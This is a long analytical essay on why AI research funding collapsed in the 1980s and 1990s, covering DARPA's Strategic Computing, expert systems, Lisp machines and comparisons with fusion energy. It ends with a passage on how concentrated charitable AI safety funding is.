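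The project succeeded in a way that nobody had planned. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student on the project, described ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer by training on about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. A neural network adjusts the strengths of connections between simple units until its outputs match the examples, so nobody has to write rules for it. Mainstream AI researchers had little interest in such methods, and a leading textbook of 1983 dismissed them in two sentences. By 1990 Pomerleau was ready to try ALVINN on the Pennsylvania Turnpike. In 1995 a later system, which combined his network approach with a model of the road, steered a Navlab for 98% of the way from Washington to San Diego.

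The comparison mostly supports Kanade. Martin's vehicle passed its early tests, which helped Cooper's successors defend the programme, and Carnegie Mellon had more years to work. But the demonstrations gave Martin an incentive to build whatever would get one vehicle around one course by a certain date, and most of what it built for them was of little use to anyone else.

### The pilot's associate and the naval systems

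In February 1986, DARPA chose two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft, for the pilot's associate. In a simulated flight in March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission and advised the pilot on evasive action. The computing for the 30-minute flight took 180 minutes, but computers were improving fast. Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, called the demonstration its high point.

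Shortly afterwards DARPA told the team to stop experimenting and produce something that could go into an existing aircraft. The agency was under political pressure to show results, and a presidential commission had urged it in 1986 to build more prototypes. The engineers fell back on safer technology. They demonstrated the final version in June 1992. Officially it was an "unqualified success", but Lizza thought its displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No such system was in operational use by the end of the decade.

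The naval project worked much better, mainly because the Navy wanted it. DARPA's contractors set up their computers near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed them the data that headquarters received. Officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong with it. By 1987 the first of five planned expert systems, which tracked the readiness of ships and helped to assign them, did in 90 minutes work that had taken the staff about 15 hours. It was a more modest tool than a self-driving scout vehicle, but it came closest to what Cooper had promised.

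### XCON and the companies that followed it

Private investors were making a similar bet on expert systems. Their favourite example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon (not the Drew McDermott of the "AI winter" panel) had delivered to the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in 1980. DEC sold computers in many combinations of parts, and XCON turned each customer's order into a complete and workable configuration. The first version had 480 rules. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

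But DEC had to keep updating the rules as its products changed. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM. XCON was probably still a worthwhile investment. Even at $200,000 a year each, those staff would have cost under $12 million a year, well below the savings DEC reported. Few other companies, however, had a problem so large and repetitive that solving it would pay for a team of that size. Buyers who had wanted to replace scarce experts had to hire equally scarce specialists to maintain the systems.

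DARPA tried to remove this obstacle. It wanted a generic "shell", an expert system with the reasoning built in and the rules left out, which any customer could fill with knowledge of its own subject. It planned systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 rules per second. In 1984 DARPA hired two young Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build competing versions. Feigenbaum, who had warned loudly about Japan, had helped to start both companies.

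Neither company succeeded. Teknowledge's shell arrived late and did not sell. General Motors, one of its main investors, wanted software in the common programming language C, but DARPA's second contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend the money on converting its product from Lisp. IntelliCorp improved a shell that it already sold but never combined all the features it had promised, and it worked mostly on tailoring systems for individual customers. In 1993 Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led Teknowledge's project, wrote that this generation of technology "had no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

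Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Companies began to buy both technologies at about the same time. Both started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, went from research prototypes to start-ups with close university ties, and earned their inventors a Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Database companies such as Oracle became some of the most successful in the world, but the expert systems industry was short-lived.

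The comparison shows that excitement alone is a poor explanation for the collapse. Haigh blames the skills that expert systems required of their buyers. The failure of DARPA's shells suggests why those skills were needed. The same database software can store a payroll and a parts list, but diagnosing an infection and configuring a computer have few rules in common, so every new expert system took months of interviews and testing.

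The expert systems market shrank but did not disappear. The National Research Council quotes a 1997 estimate that North American sales were roughly $250 million a year and that more than 12,000 stand-alone systems were in use. Gensym, founded in 1986 by a graduate of MIT's AI laboratory, built a substantial business on expert systems.

### Lisp machines and cheap workstations

Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers. Two companies that came out of MIT sold machines with processors designed for Lisp, and DARPA was an important customer. In March 1984 its purchasing agent, the Information Sciences Institute in California, ordered 30 machines from one of the manufacturers, Symbolics, for $2.8 million, or about $93,000 each. By the end of 1985 the institute had spent over $8 million.

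By 1986, according to the Good Science Project's history of the purchases, almost all researchers had come to prefer general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun, which cost a third or a quarter as much and were now fast enough to run Lisp. By 1992, DARPA had spent a little over $15 million on equipment under the scheme. It had therefore spent more than half of that in the first two years, then only about $1 million a year on computers of all kinds.

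DARPA's orders are only a rough guide to total sales of Lisp machines, and its budget cuts in 1987 and 1988 also reduced those orders. But its researchers were a large part of a small market, so their change of preference must have hurt the manufacturers badly. The researchers wanted to run the same programs on cheaper computers and had not lost faith in AI. Japan's Fifth Generation hardware lost its advantage in the same way a few years later.

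### Budget cuts before the change of mind

Strategic Computing received less money than planned from early on:

| Fiscal year | Planned, $ million | Allocated, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 116 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |

Over these four years the programme got about 77% of what DARPA had intended, and by 1990 its annual budget was below $100 million. The 1985 shortfall arose largely because some chip research moved to Reagan's missile defence programme. In 1986 Congress set aside $12 million of the money for a computing centre at Syracuse University.

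The largest cut came from an effort to balance the federal budget and had little to do with AI. In December 1985 Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which forced automatic spending reductions. He exempted military pay and missile defence, so other defence programmes lost more. Between January and July 1986 the budget of DARPA's computing offices fell by 31%, from $244.5 million to $169.4 million. AI was cut less than hardware. Its Strategic Computing funding fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and recovered the next year, while the budget for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million to under $25 million.

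Some of DARPA's leaders had also lost interest. James Tegnalia, the acting director in late 1985, cared more about weapons than computers and held back part of the computing budget. But until 1987, AI researchers lost money mainly because of the federal deficit and competition from other military projects, and they would probably have lost some of it however well their systems had worked.

### Jack Schwartz's cuts

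This changed in the autumn of 1987, when Jacob "Jack" Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over the office that had replaced IPTO. He thought AI was possible in principle but nowhere near ready. In an encyclopedia article that year, he had argued that the field had found no general principles of intelligence, and that expert systems worked only because clever programmers had narrowed the task. If he was right, the generic shell that DARPA was paying for could not be built.

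Schwartz also disagreed with the way DARPA chose its projects. He compared the agency to a swimmer who picks a destination and struggles towards it whatever the current. He wanted it to act like a surfer and wait for a good wave, because its budget was tiny next to industry's. He argued that more money could not produce missing ideas, and that existing methods would not lead to AI however hard DARPA pushed researchers.

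Schwartz toured the laboratories to see whether he was wrong. At Carnegie Mellon, researchers spent half an hour showing him measured improvements in speech recognition, navigation and language processing. He told them he "didn't see any new ideas". Richard Fikes, who had led IntelliCorp's project, remembered researchers standing alone at the far end of a hotel dining hall, with fifteen minutes to justify their funding. He called it "Kafkaesque". Feigenbaum, whose methods Schwartz liked least, thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

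DARPA's combined spending on AI and robotics fell by about a third, from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990, and neither Teknowledge nor IntelliCorp got another contract for its shell. But Schwartz increased the budgets for speech recognition and Navlab, and he started new work on neural networks and machine learning. These choices look good in hindsight, and they suggest that he did not simply want to punish the field. His superior, Craig Fields, who had pressed him to cut further, later restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

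Schwartz also had a stake in the decision. He had helped design a parallel computer, and he chose to back parallel computing. Overpromising affected his decision, though less directly than it had affected Lighthill's. He regarded Strategic Computing as an optimistic idea that DARPA had sold during a panic over Japan. But his main complaint was that the science had stalled, and he would have made it even if Cooper had promised nothing.

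### The turn to high-performance computing

The parallel computers had advanced faster than any other part of Strategic Computing. DARPA had wanted them for AI programs, which manipulate symbols, but their designers found that they were also good at the numerical calculations that scientists and engineers needed. The best known was the Connection Machine, which had about 65,000 simple processors. Its manufacturer improved the machine's arithmetic for a second model in 1987.

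Stephen Squires, who ran this work, became director of Strategic Computing in 1989 and wrote a plan for a second phase. The plan made machine intelligence a branch of software rather than a separate goal of the programme. DARPA never released it. The agency had published its last annual report on the programme in 1988, and when Fields, by then DARPA's director, testified to Congress in March 1990, he did not mention Strategic Computing by name. A new government initiative in high-performance computing, aimed at large scientific problems, absorbed the parallel computers and most of the attention. Strategic Computing disappeared from DARPA's budget in 1993.

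Congress had been asking for results, but DARPA never formally told it what had become of the promises of 1983. Cooper had left in 1985 and Kahn soon after, so neither was there to answer for them. Most of the consequences fell on the AI researchers whose contracts ended, including some who had thought the plan too ambitious from the start.

In *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of Roland's book in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic noted that 90% of the Connection Machine supercomputers went to federal agencies or defence contractors, and that the manufacturer later went bankrupt. Alic nevertheless thought it misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, because it mixed research with development and no single measure suits both. He also criticised the book for not comparing the programme with similar work funded by DARPA and other agencies. Roland's figures therefore cover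 only one large sponsor's programme, and American AI funding as a whole may have fallen by more or less.

### Why speech recognition did well

DARPA had abandoned speech research in 1976 and returned to it under Strategic Computing. In January 1986 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a system that could recognise 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker. A year later its vocabulary was 1,000 words, with 95% accuracy. The 1983 plan had called for 10,000 words. DARPA never had to lower this target, and researchers had systems that met it by the end of the programme.

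Speech researchers also faced regular tests, but unlike Martin Marietta's, these compared competing systems. Every year DARPA and the government's standards laboratory evaluated the systems on the same tasks and recordings. Companies and universities without DARPA contracts also took part, including some in Europe. Everyone could see which methods made the fewest mistakes, and the best ones spread quickly. The National Research Council reports a complaint that this narrowed the range of ideas people tried, but the steady progress seems to have been worth it. Other teams learned much less from a vehicle demonstration, which showed only whether one machine had finished one course.

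The brokerage firm Charles Schwab later used DARPA's technology for a telephone service that recognised the names of 13,000 securities, and in Bosnia the military used translation devices based on it.

### McDermott's worst case, checked

Drew McDermott had warned of this in 1984, when Strategic Computing was only months old, while introducing a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Companies were hiring anyone with a few months' experience, and the conference had begun to feel like a trade show. McDermott spoke of a "deep unease" among researchers, who feared that such high expectations would end in disaster. He sketched a worst case, about five years away, that some people were already calling the "AI winter", though he considered it unlikely.

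| McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles "fail to roll" and Strategic Computing collapses | The vehicle did roll, but DARPA cancelled it in 1988; the programme shrank and merged into another |
| Japan's project goes nowhere and its government leaves computing | The project ended on schedule and the government stayed |
| Every start-up fails | Most did, but several survived |
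| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Many gave up on expert systems; DEC kept a large staff, and IBM continued with speech |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | DARPA's AI and robotics spending fell by about a third in two years |
| Everybody renames their research | Some did, for several reasons |

McDermott was right about the direction of nearly everything, which is impressive for a forecast made at the height of a boom, but the actual losses were partial on almost every point. Haigh's claim that by the end of the decade the apocalypse was taking place "just as described" is therefore too strong.

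The renaming is the hardest to judge. Builders of expert systems increasingly called them "knowledge-based systems". The National Research Council explains that some users preferred this name because "expert" was an overstatement, which suggests embarrassment about past promises. But "expert systems" had itself been a less controversial name for AI in the early 1980s. Neural network researchers had begun calling their subject "machine learning" or "pattern recognition" during the boom, because the leaders of AI had defined the field in a way that excluded them.

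Successful work also tended to stop being called AI. Allen Newell spent years on a system to help run an aircraft carrier, and when a friend asked him how much AI it contained, he answered "none". If AI researchers stopped counting a technique as AI once it worked, the field's record left out many of its successes but kept its failures.

### How deep the winter was

The clearest sign of lost belief is the decline in how often books mentioned the field. In the late 1980s, "expert systems" was about as common in English-language books as "artificial intelligence". Both phrases fell steeply in the 1990s, and by 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak. These counts are as crude as those for the 1970s, but such a large and long fall is hard to explain without a loss of interest.

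Haigh also points to the Turing Award, which AI researchers dominated in its first ten years. Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon shared the 1994 prize, but nobody from AI won in the next sixteen years, from 1995 to 2010. This gap is weak evidence of a decline after 1987, because an even longer one, between Newell and Simon's award in 1975 and the 1994 prize, covered the whole of the 1980s boom. Committees also tend to honour work that is many years old, so the awards better reflect AI's standing among computer scientists over several decades.

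Conference attendance would be a better measure, because people decide every year whether to go. Roland reports that attendance at the American association's meetings grew rapidly in the early 1980s, but he gives no figures against which to measure a later fall. At least one branch of the field was still growing at the end of the decade. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* records that researchers who studied how to store knowledge in computers, the central problem in expert systems, started their own series of international conferences in 1989.

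University teaching of AI expanded too. In 1978 the ACM had recommended that computer science departments offer AI only as an optional course. A task force that reported in 1988 listed AI and robotics among nine core areas, and the ACM's 1991 curriculum included some AI for every student, although nine hours of lectures were considered enough. Haigh studied computer science at Manchester in the early 1990s. He remembers four AI lecturers and a group of funded doctoral students who worked without gigantic grants and taught a well-established set of techniques.

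The winter also did not affect every country. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh thinks that the decline may not have extended beyond the United States and Britain, and that historians writing in English have treated AI as an almost entirely Anglo-American project.

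## What the collapses had in common and how far overpromising explains them

In the table below, recovery means that substantial money returned to the same line of research, unless the entry gives another measure.

| Case | Promise and who made it | Who decided | Immediate trigger | Size of the cut | Losses | Years to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966 | Researchers: usable translation of Russian, soon | Defense Department, CIA and NSF | The ALPAC report | Nearly all American funding | American research on the subject, and its reputation | About 20 |
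| British AI, 1973 | Some researchers: all-purpose machine intelligence, perhaps in the 1980s | Science Research Council | The Lighthill report | Unknown | Edinburgh's robot project; scientists who emigrated | About 10 |
| DARPA, 1970s | Simon and Minsky: human-level machines within a generation; SRI: robots for hostile environments | DARPA's directors and IPTO | Demands for military usefulness | Small at the three main universities; heavy for robotics at SRI and for speech | Two lines of research; freedom to choose projects | About 7 for speech |
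| Fifth Generation, 1992–95 | MITI: a reasoning computer with 1,000 processors, and hopes of much more | MITI | The planned end of the project | 82% in two years | Logic programming's place in a national programme | None for logic programming; other computing research continued |
| Strategic Computing and expert systems, from 1987 | DARPA's director: three military machines by set dates; start-ups: software to replace scarce experts | DARPA's managers; corporate customers | A sceptical new office director; cheap workstations; high upkeep | About a third of DARPA's AI and robotics spending | The self-driving vehicle, the generic shells, most start-ups | About 4 for much of DARPA's basic AI budget; about 20 for the field's standing |

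Five cases are a weak basis for a general rule, and all of them were chosen because something went wrong. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that people made overoptimistic forecasts about computer graphics, databases and scientific computing in the same years. Those fields eventually exceeded the forecasts. Exaggeration was therefore normal in computing and can't by itself explain why sponsors turned against AI.

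### Broken promises

If broken promises cause funding cuts, the people who promised the most should lose the most money, and those who delivered what they promised should keep their funding. Machine translation fits this pattern best. Its sponsors had paid for a usable product, and ALPAC found that they had not received one. The field that had made the promise then lost nearly all its funding.

Overpromising explains DARPA's decisions in the 1970s worst. Simon and Minsky had made the boldest forecasts in the field, yet their universities kept most of their money. The speech researchers had persuaded their sponsor to accept a tenth of the vocabulary he wanted and then roughly met that target, but DARPA still ended their project. By 1974, only Simon's ten-year predictions had expired. His 1960 forecasts that machines would be able to do people's work had deadlines of 20 and 25 years, so a sponsor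 could doubt them but could not yet say they had failed.

Britain falls in between. Lighthill quoted failed forecasts, but he still supported speech recognition and machine translation, which he thought had also failed. The council already distrusted the field before his report. In a panel discussion published by Archives of IT, Agar quotes the 1971 letter in which the council's chairman invited Lighthill to review AI and described it as the preserve of experts and "perhaps sometimes plausible charlatans". Researchers' claims may therefore have done much of their damage before Lighthill collected any.

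### Sponsors whose priorities changed

A change in what funders wanted best explains DARPA's cuts in the 1970s. Congress and the agency's directors began to ask what research would do for the armed forces, and researchers had trouble justifying projects that had been acceptable in 1965. This explanation fits machine translation least well, since the three agencies funding it wanted readable translations from Russian in 1966, just as they had in 1956.

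Explaining the collapses by sponsors' changed priorities risks being true by definition, because any sponsor who stops paying has in some sense changed priorities. The explanation is informative only if the change came from outside the research, as it did with the Vietnam-era rules and the automatic budget cuts of 1986. Jack Schwartz's cuts at DARPA mostly don't meet that condition, because he reduced spending on expert systems when he thought the science had stalled. He was judging the work, though that is still different from punishing a broken promise.

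### Few sponsors and few customers

Haigh argues that AI was vulnerable to government agencies' decisions because it had few laboratories, needed costly computers and had nothing to sell. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. The NSF, the obvious alternative source of funding, had no computer science directorate in the 1950s and 1960s and made few grants for computing research.

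This explanation fits Britain best. One council paid for most of the work, so when it withdrew, researchers who wanted to continue often had to leave the country. But dependence on one sponsor makes a cut more damaging; it does not cause the cut. The Fifth Generation depended entirely on one ministry, MITI, and had no customers, yet it had the gentlest ending of the five because MITI had agreed to a fixed term and kept to it.

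Overpromising explains the collapse of expert systems least well. Unlike earlier AI, expert systems had private investors, competing suppliers and thousands of users. One founder told Haigh's source that new systems were appearing at "what seemed like one a week". The market collapsed anyway because many customers did not think the systems were worth their upkeep, which the boom had made more expensive by driving up specialists' wages. Even so, some customers kept buying expert systems long after DARPA had lost interest.

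Overpromising seems to have been a main cause of the collapse in machine translation and a contributing cause in Britain and in Strategic Computing. It explains little of DARPA's cuts in the 1970s or the end of the Fifth Generation project. Where it did matter, it usually gave sponsors who already had doubts unmet promises to quote.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

According to sociologists who study expectations in science, promises can start doing damage while people are still trying to keep them, not only after they fail. Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that promises turn into requirements.

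Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, summarise the process as starting with a vague picture of a possible world. People who take the picture seriously then specify the functions a technology would need to bring it about. Those functions define a "protected space", meaning a funded project whose members can work on the problem without justifying it every day. The results lead to revised promises and new requirements. After several rounds, the gap between promise and performance may narrow, but it doesn't always.

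According to Joly and Le Renard (2021) in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*, promises make a technology seem necessary, attract resources, and give scattered groups a shared idea of who should do what. But a promise must sound new enough to matter and rest on enough experience to be believable, and meeting one condition makes it harder to meet the other.

Strategic Computing shows how promises can hurt research in the middle of the cycle. Martin Marietta had to hold demonstrations on the dates Cooper had given Congress, and passing them left little time to improve the vision software. ICOT's target of 1,000 processors likewise made it hard to change course. Counting only broken promises would miss both problems.

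Van Lente also has an explanation for sudden collapses, and Brown (2003) applies it to biotechnology in *Hope Against Hype*. As problems mount, a technology's advocates have to sound more confident to keep their supporters. Eventually they can't keep this up, confidence collapses, and people look for someone to blame. Brown's example is transplanting animal organs into people. In the 1990s it seemed "just around the corner" to British regulators. Then the drug company Novartis almost overnight withdrew its money from Imutran, the British firm doing the work.

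AI's history fits this pattern only loosely. McDermott and others voiced doubts publicly at the height of the boom, and Strategic Computing faded from DARPA's budget over several years without anyone formally taking the blame. The CIA had stopped paying for Georgetown's machine translation three years before ALPAC reported. The later part fits better. Borup and Konrad note that expectations can grow again after a disappointment, sometimes with nearly the same content, as happened with speech recognition.

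Brown adds that claims tend to become stronger as they spread beyond the laboratory, because the doubts that researchers know about get left out. The *Life* article on Shakey looks like a case of this. Brown also holds scientists partly responsible, since they help to write the press releases. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, thought that promises about new technology had recently become more exaggerated, and Joly and Le Renard agree.

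### Galanos's objection to "winters"

*To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters* (Galanos, 2023) objects to dividing AI's history into seasons because the word "winter" suggests that research stopped, when much of it continued under other names. The 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that popularised backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, does not use the term "AI". Nor does the 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures used in 2012 to demonstrate the effectiveness of neural networks. The paper presented the collection as a way to organise the images on the internet.

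Sponsors also treated neural networks as separate from AI. When DARPA reviewed neural networks in 1988, the study's leader listed AI as an advance that had already matured and neural networks as the next one. Funding for neural networks would therefore not have counted as AI funding, although almost everyone would count it as that now.

This is a good reason to distrust any measure that relies on the label, including counts of phrases in books. It also weakens the last column of the table, because a field can appear to recover just because people start using its old name again. DARPA's cut of a third is less affected because it covered robotics as well as AI, but that figure could still leave out work the agency funded as software.

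Galanos, though, overstates how much of the change was one of language. People lost their jobs, and Freddy's builders and the staff of failed start-ups did not continue the same work under a new name. Renaming was also easier for some than for others. A specialist in machine vision could present the same research as image processing, while a company that sold expert system shells had no other product. Galanos quotes a better description from Roland's history, in which AI as a whole fell into a winter while many of its components became ubiquitous.

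### Fusion energy, which missed its dates and survived

Fusion researchers, who hope to produce power by joining light atomic nuclei, have been missing deadlines for about as long as AI researchers have. But the American government has funded their work continuously since 1951, as the Institute for Progress notes.

In the early 1970s, officials expected a demonstration fusion reactor in the mid-1990s, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a history written for Congress. By 1974 they expected it in the late 1990s, and by 1976 they expected it between 2005 and 2010. The congressional committee in charge called the second delay "unacceptable" and responded by adding money, as it had in 1974. Between 1973 and 1977, the annual budget for magnetic fusion, the main approach, rose from $144 million to $815 million in 2000 prices.

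The history of fusion funding is probably the best evidence against a simple link between missed forecasts and cuts. The 1973 oil crisis made new energy sources urgent, so Congress treated delay as a reason to push harder. When energy became less pressing in the 1980s, further delays had the opposite effect. Officials told Congress in the early 1980s that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away, and Rowberg thinks the cost of funding research for that long was a major reason for the cuts that followed.

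By 1999 the magnetic fusion budget had fallen to $235 million in the same prices, 71% below its peak, and in 1996 alone it dropped by about a third. DARPA's AI and robotics budget fell by less in its worst two years. Fusion's programme survived with much less funding, so it is a less encouraging example than it first appears.

Several things kept the programme alive:

- Congress largely judged fusion by what it added to physics, much as it judged research on subatomic particles. Lighthill's critics had asked for AI to receive the same treatment, as basic research.
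- Nobody expected fusion to replace oil at once or to compete directly with existing nuclear plants, so no rival product could embarrass it in the way that human translators embarrassed machine translation.
- Progress was measurable. The power that experiments produced rose nearly a trillionfold in about 30 years, although the best machines in 1999 still gave back only about 0.6 of the power used to heat the fuel, and a reactor would need more than 10 times that heating power.
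- There was a second sponsor with different motives. The nuclear weapons programme paid for fusion by laser.

Conn (1999), a fusion researcher with good reason to credit the science, concludes in *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future* that outside events caused every large rise and fall in fusion funding since 1970. In his view, scientific progress at best brought small increases and perhaps "a floor beneath the program's budget".

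Fusion's defenders instead blame the missed dates on decades of inadequate funding, as in Columbia Engineering's *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, warns that when a technology disappoints, its promoters blame a shortage of money and nobody examines their credibility.

In this case one can partly check the excuse. In 1979 the Department of Energy estimated that a demonstration plant by 2000 would cost $11.9 billion in 1981 prices, and Congress wrote the date into law the next year. Rowberg's budget table implies that Congress then supplied only about 42% of that sum by 2000, after inflation. More money might not have produced a working plant, but the forecast had specified a cost that Congress did not meet. Simon's forecasts specified no cost, so he alone was responsible for their failure.

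France's fast breeder reactor, which was supposed to regenerate its own fuel, survived in yet another way. According to Joly and Le Renard, its supporters lowered the promise before anyone could test it. While the full-size Superphénix was still under construction, they began to call it an early prototype for a cheaper design. In 1994, after seven years of operation with several shutdowns, the government reclassified it as a research reactor and said that breeders might still be necessary in the very long term. Because this new promise had no date, it was hard to break, but it also gave the government little reason to hurry.

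### What the promises paid for

Military money also built the laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and Haigh credits AI's founders with a central role in creating what are still the top three American computer science programmes. He calls the founders "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of an enormous Cold War budget to their own obsessions. On that view, computing gained a great deal at very little loss to the sponsors.

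It is less certain how much of this money the promises raised. Licklider already knew of a sober timetable for AI when he began funding it generously. Strategic Computing is much better evidence that promises raised money, because Congress wanted concrete ones, which Cooper made after Kahn would not. Some of the money went to Carnegie Mellon's Navlab, so its researchers' patient work depended on a budget that Cooper's promises had raised.

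Exaggeration can also prompt people to act when everyone is waiting for someone else to go first. Bakker and Budde, in *Technological hype and disappointment*, found that excitement about hydrogen fuel cells broke such a deadlock and started a real race to innovate. Brown thinks a new field almost has to exaggerate to win allies, and that nobody can neatly separate the exaggeration from the forecast.

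By contrast, Brown argues that high expectations bring "famine and feast" to researchers who might have done better with smaller, steadier support. Machine translation allows a rough comparison. By Hutchins's estimate, it received $12 or $13 million before ALPAC, and then almost nothing from American sponsors for twenty years. Pierce's proposal for linguistic research, at $2.5 to $3 million a year, would have come to $50 or $60 million over those twenty years. The optimists' best argument is that nobody knows whether sponsors would have kept paying for such unexciting work.

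### Who gained and who paid

The people who made the boldest promises mostly did well. Simon and Minsky both won the Turing Award and kept their laboratories. Feigenbaum, who campaigned for a national effort on expert systems, co-founded three companies and won the award in 1994. Cooper left DARPA two years after persuading Congress to fund Strategic Computing, well before the promised machines were due.

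Many of the people hurt by the cuts had promised little or nothing. The speech researchers had argued for a modest target. Some of the computer scientists who lost contracts after 1987 had thought Strategic Computing too ambitious from the start. Hinton began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972, just as Lighthill was finishing his survey, and Galanos writes that Hinton had no job when he completed the degree. The cuts were probably only part of the reason, because most AI researchers at the time thought his work on neural networks was doomed.

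Fusion researchers treated each other in much the same way. According to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, when budgets fell in the 1980s, managers cut other magnetic approaches to protect the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber that had become the favourite design.

Booms also hurt some researchers. Chris Reynolds, who spoke on the same Archives of IT panel as Agar, developed CODIL, a computer language meant to let office staff see and understand everything the machine did. He recalls that it got excellent reviews when he demonstrated it on a cheap home computer. When he pinned the reviews to a noticeboard at Brunel University, someone told him to take them down because AI was about winning grants for big computers. A new head of department also told him that his approach must be wrong because it did not match conventional AI. Reynolds gave up the project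 and retired early, while also coping with a suicide in his family. This is one man's memory of his own project, and CODIL may not have deserved more money, but his account suggests that fashionable promises can crowd out more modest work.

The timing of gains and losses helps explain why researchers kept overpromising after they had seen the consequences. A bold forecast brings in money within a year or two, and most of it goes to the forecaster's own laboratory. The disappointment comes five or ten years later and affects everyone in the field. McCarthy wished in 1974 that his colleagues would be more cautious, and McDermott warned them in 1984, but neither could make a rival laboratory promise less.

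## Who pays for AI safety research and what that money depends on

AI safety research has many more sponsors than AI research had in the 1960s, but one of them, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), supplies most of the charitable money. It also paid for Muehlhauser's review of early AI forecasts. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Charitable funding for AI safety therefore depends heavily on the couple's wealth and their advisers' beliefs.

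### How much money there is

The most complete public count of charitable funding is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a website for small grants and is one of the funders it lists. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million | What the figures count |
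|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Two public lists of grants for 2025; its own forecast for 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | An estimate; it had published no list of these grants by November |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Mostly gifts it recommends to rich donors; the 2026 figure is an old target |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit for 2026 that includes causes other than AI |
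| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 | A plan mentioned in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Recommended grants; only the main round for 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Its AI safety programme; an estimate for 2026 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Recorded grants for 2025; estimates for 2026 |
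| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Even Coefficient Giving's funding for 2025 has three defensible totals. The $409 million in the table includes $85 million from a fund that covers global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) puts funding for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations) at $351 million. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical safety research alone at $157 million, which is up from $46 million in 2024 but less than two-fifths of the $409 million.

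The 2026 column probably overstates what researchers will spend this year, because it counts commitments, some of which cover more than one year. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August, more than in all of 2025 by the same definition. But its grant of over $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, covers two years, and its $68 million grant to Epoch AI, a forecasting and data group, covers three.

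The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025, about $30 million, or 86% of its money, went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

Governments don't publish figures for AI safety spending that are easy to add up. Britain launched a taskforce with £100 million in 2023, and it later became the AI Security Institute. The institute's Alignment Project has a pooled fund of over £27 million, but Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the backers, so only part of the money is public. In the United States, DARPA and the NSF now run a joint programme called AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

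Spending on the companies' own safety teams is the largest unknown. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) guessed that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and called the companies' spending on those jobs a rounding error beside their other spending. It could still be a lot of money by charitable standards. If the flight carried 400 people and each cost an invented but plausible $1 million a year in pay and computing, the total would be $400 million, about what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

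*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses the share of each company's publications that are about safety as a rough substitute for budgets. This probably overstates safety's share of spending, because companies have commercial reasons to keep other research secret and strong reasons to publish safety work.

### How concentrated the charitable money is

Economists measure concentration by squaring each participant's share of the total and adding the squares. Suppose four funders provide 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of a field's money. The calculation is:

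0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42

The result would be 1 with a single funder and nearly 0 with a large number of tiny ones. Squaring gives disproportionate weight to the biggest funder, whose departure would do the most damage. Dividing 1 by the result gives about 2.4, the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated.

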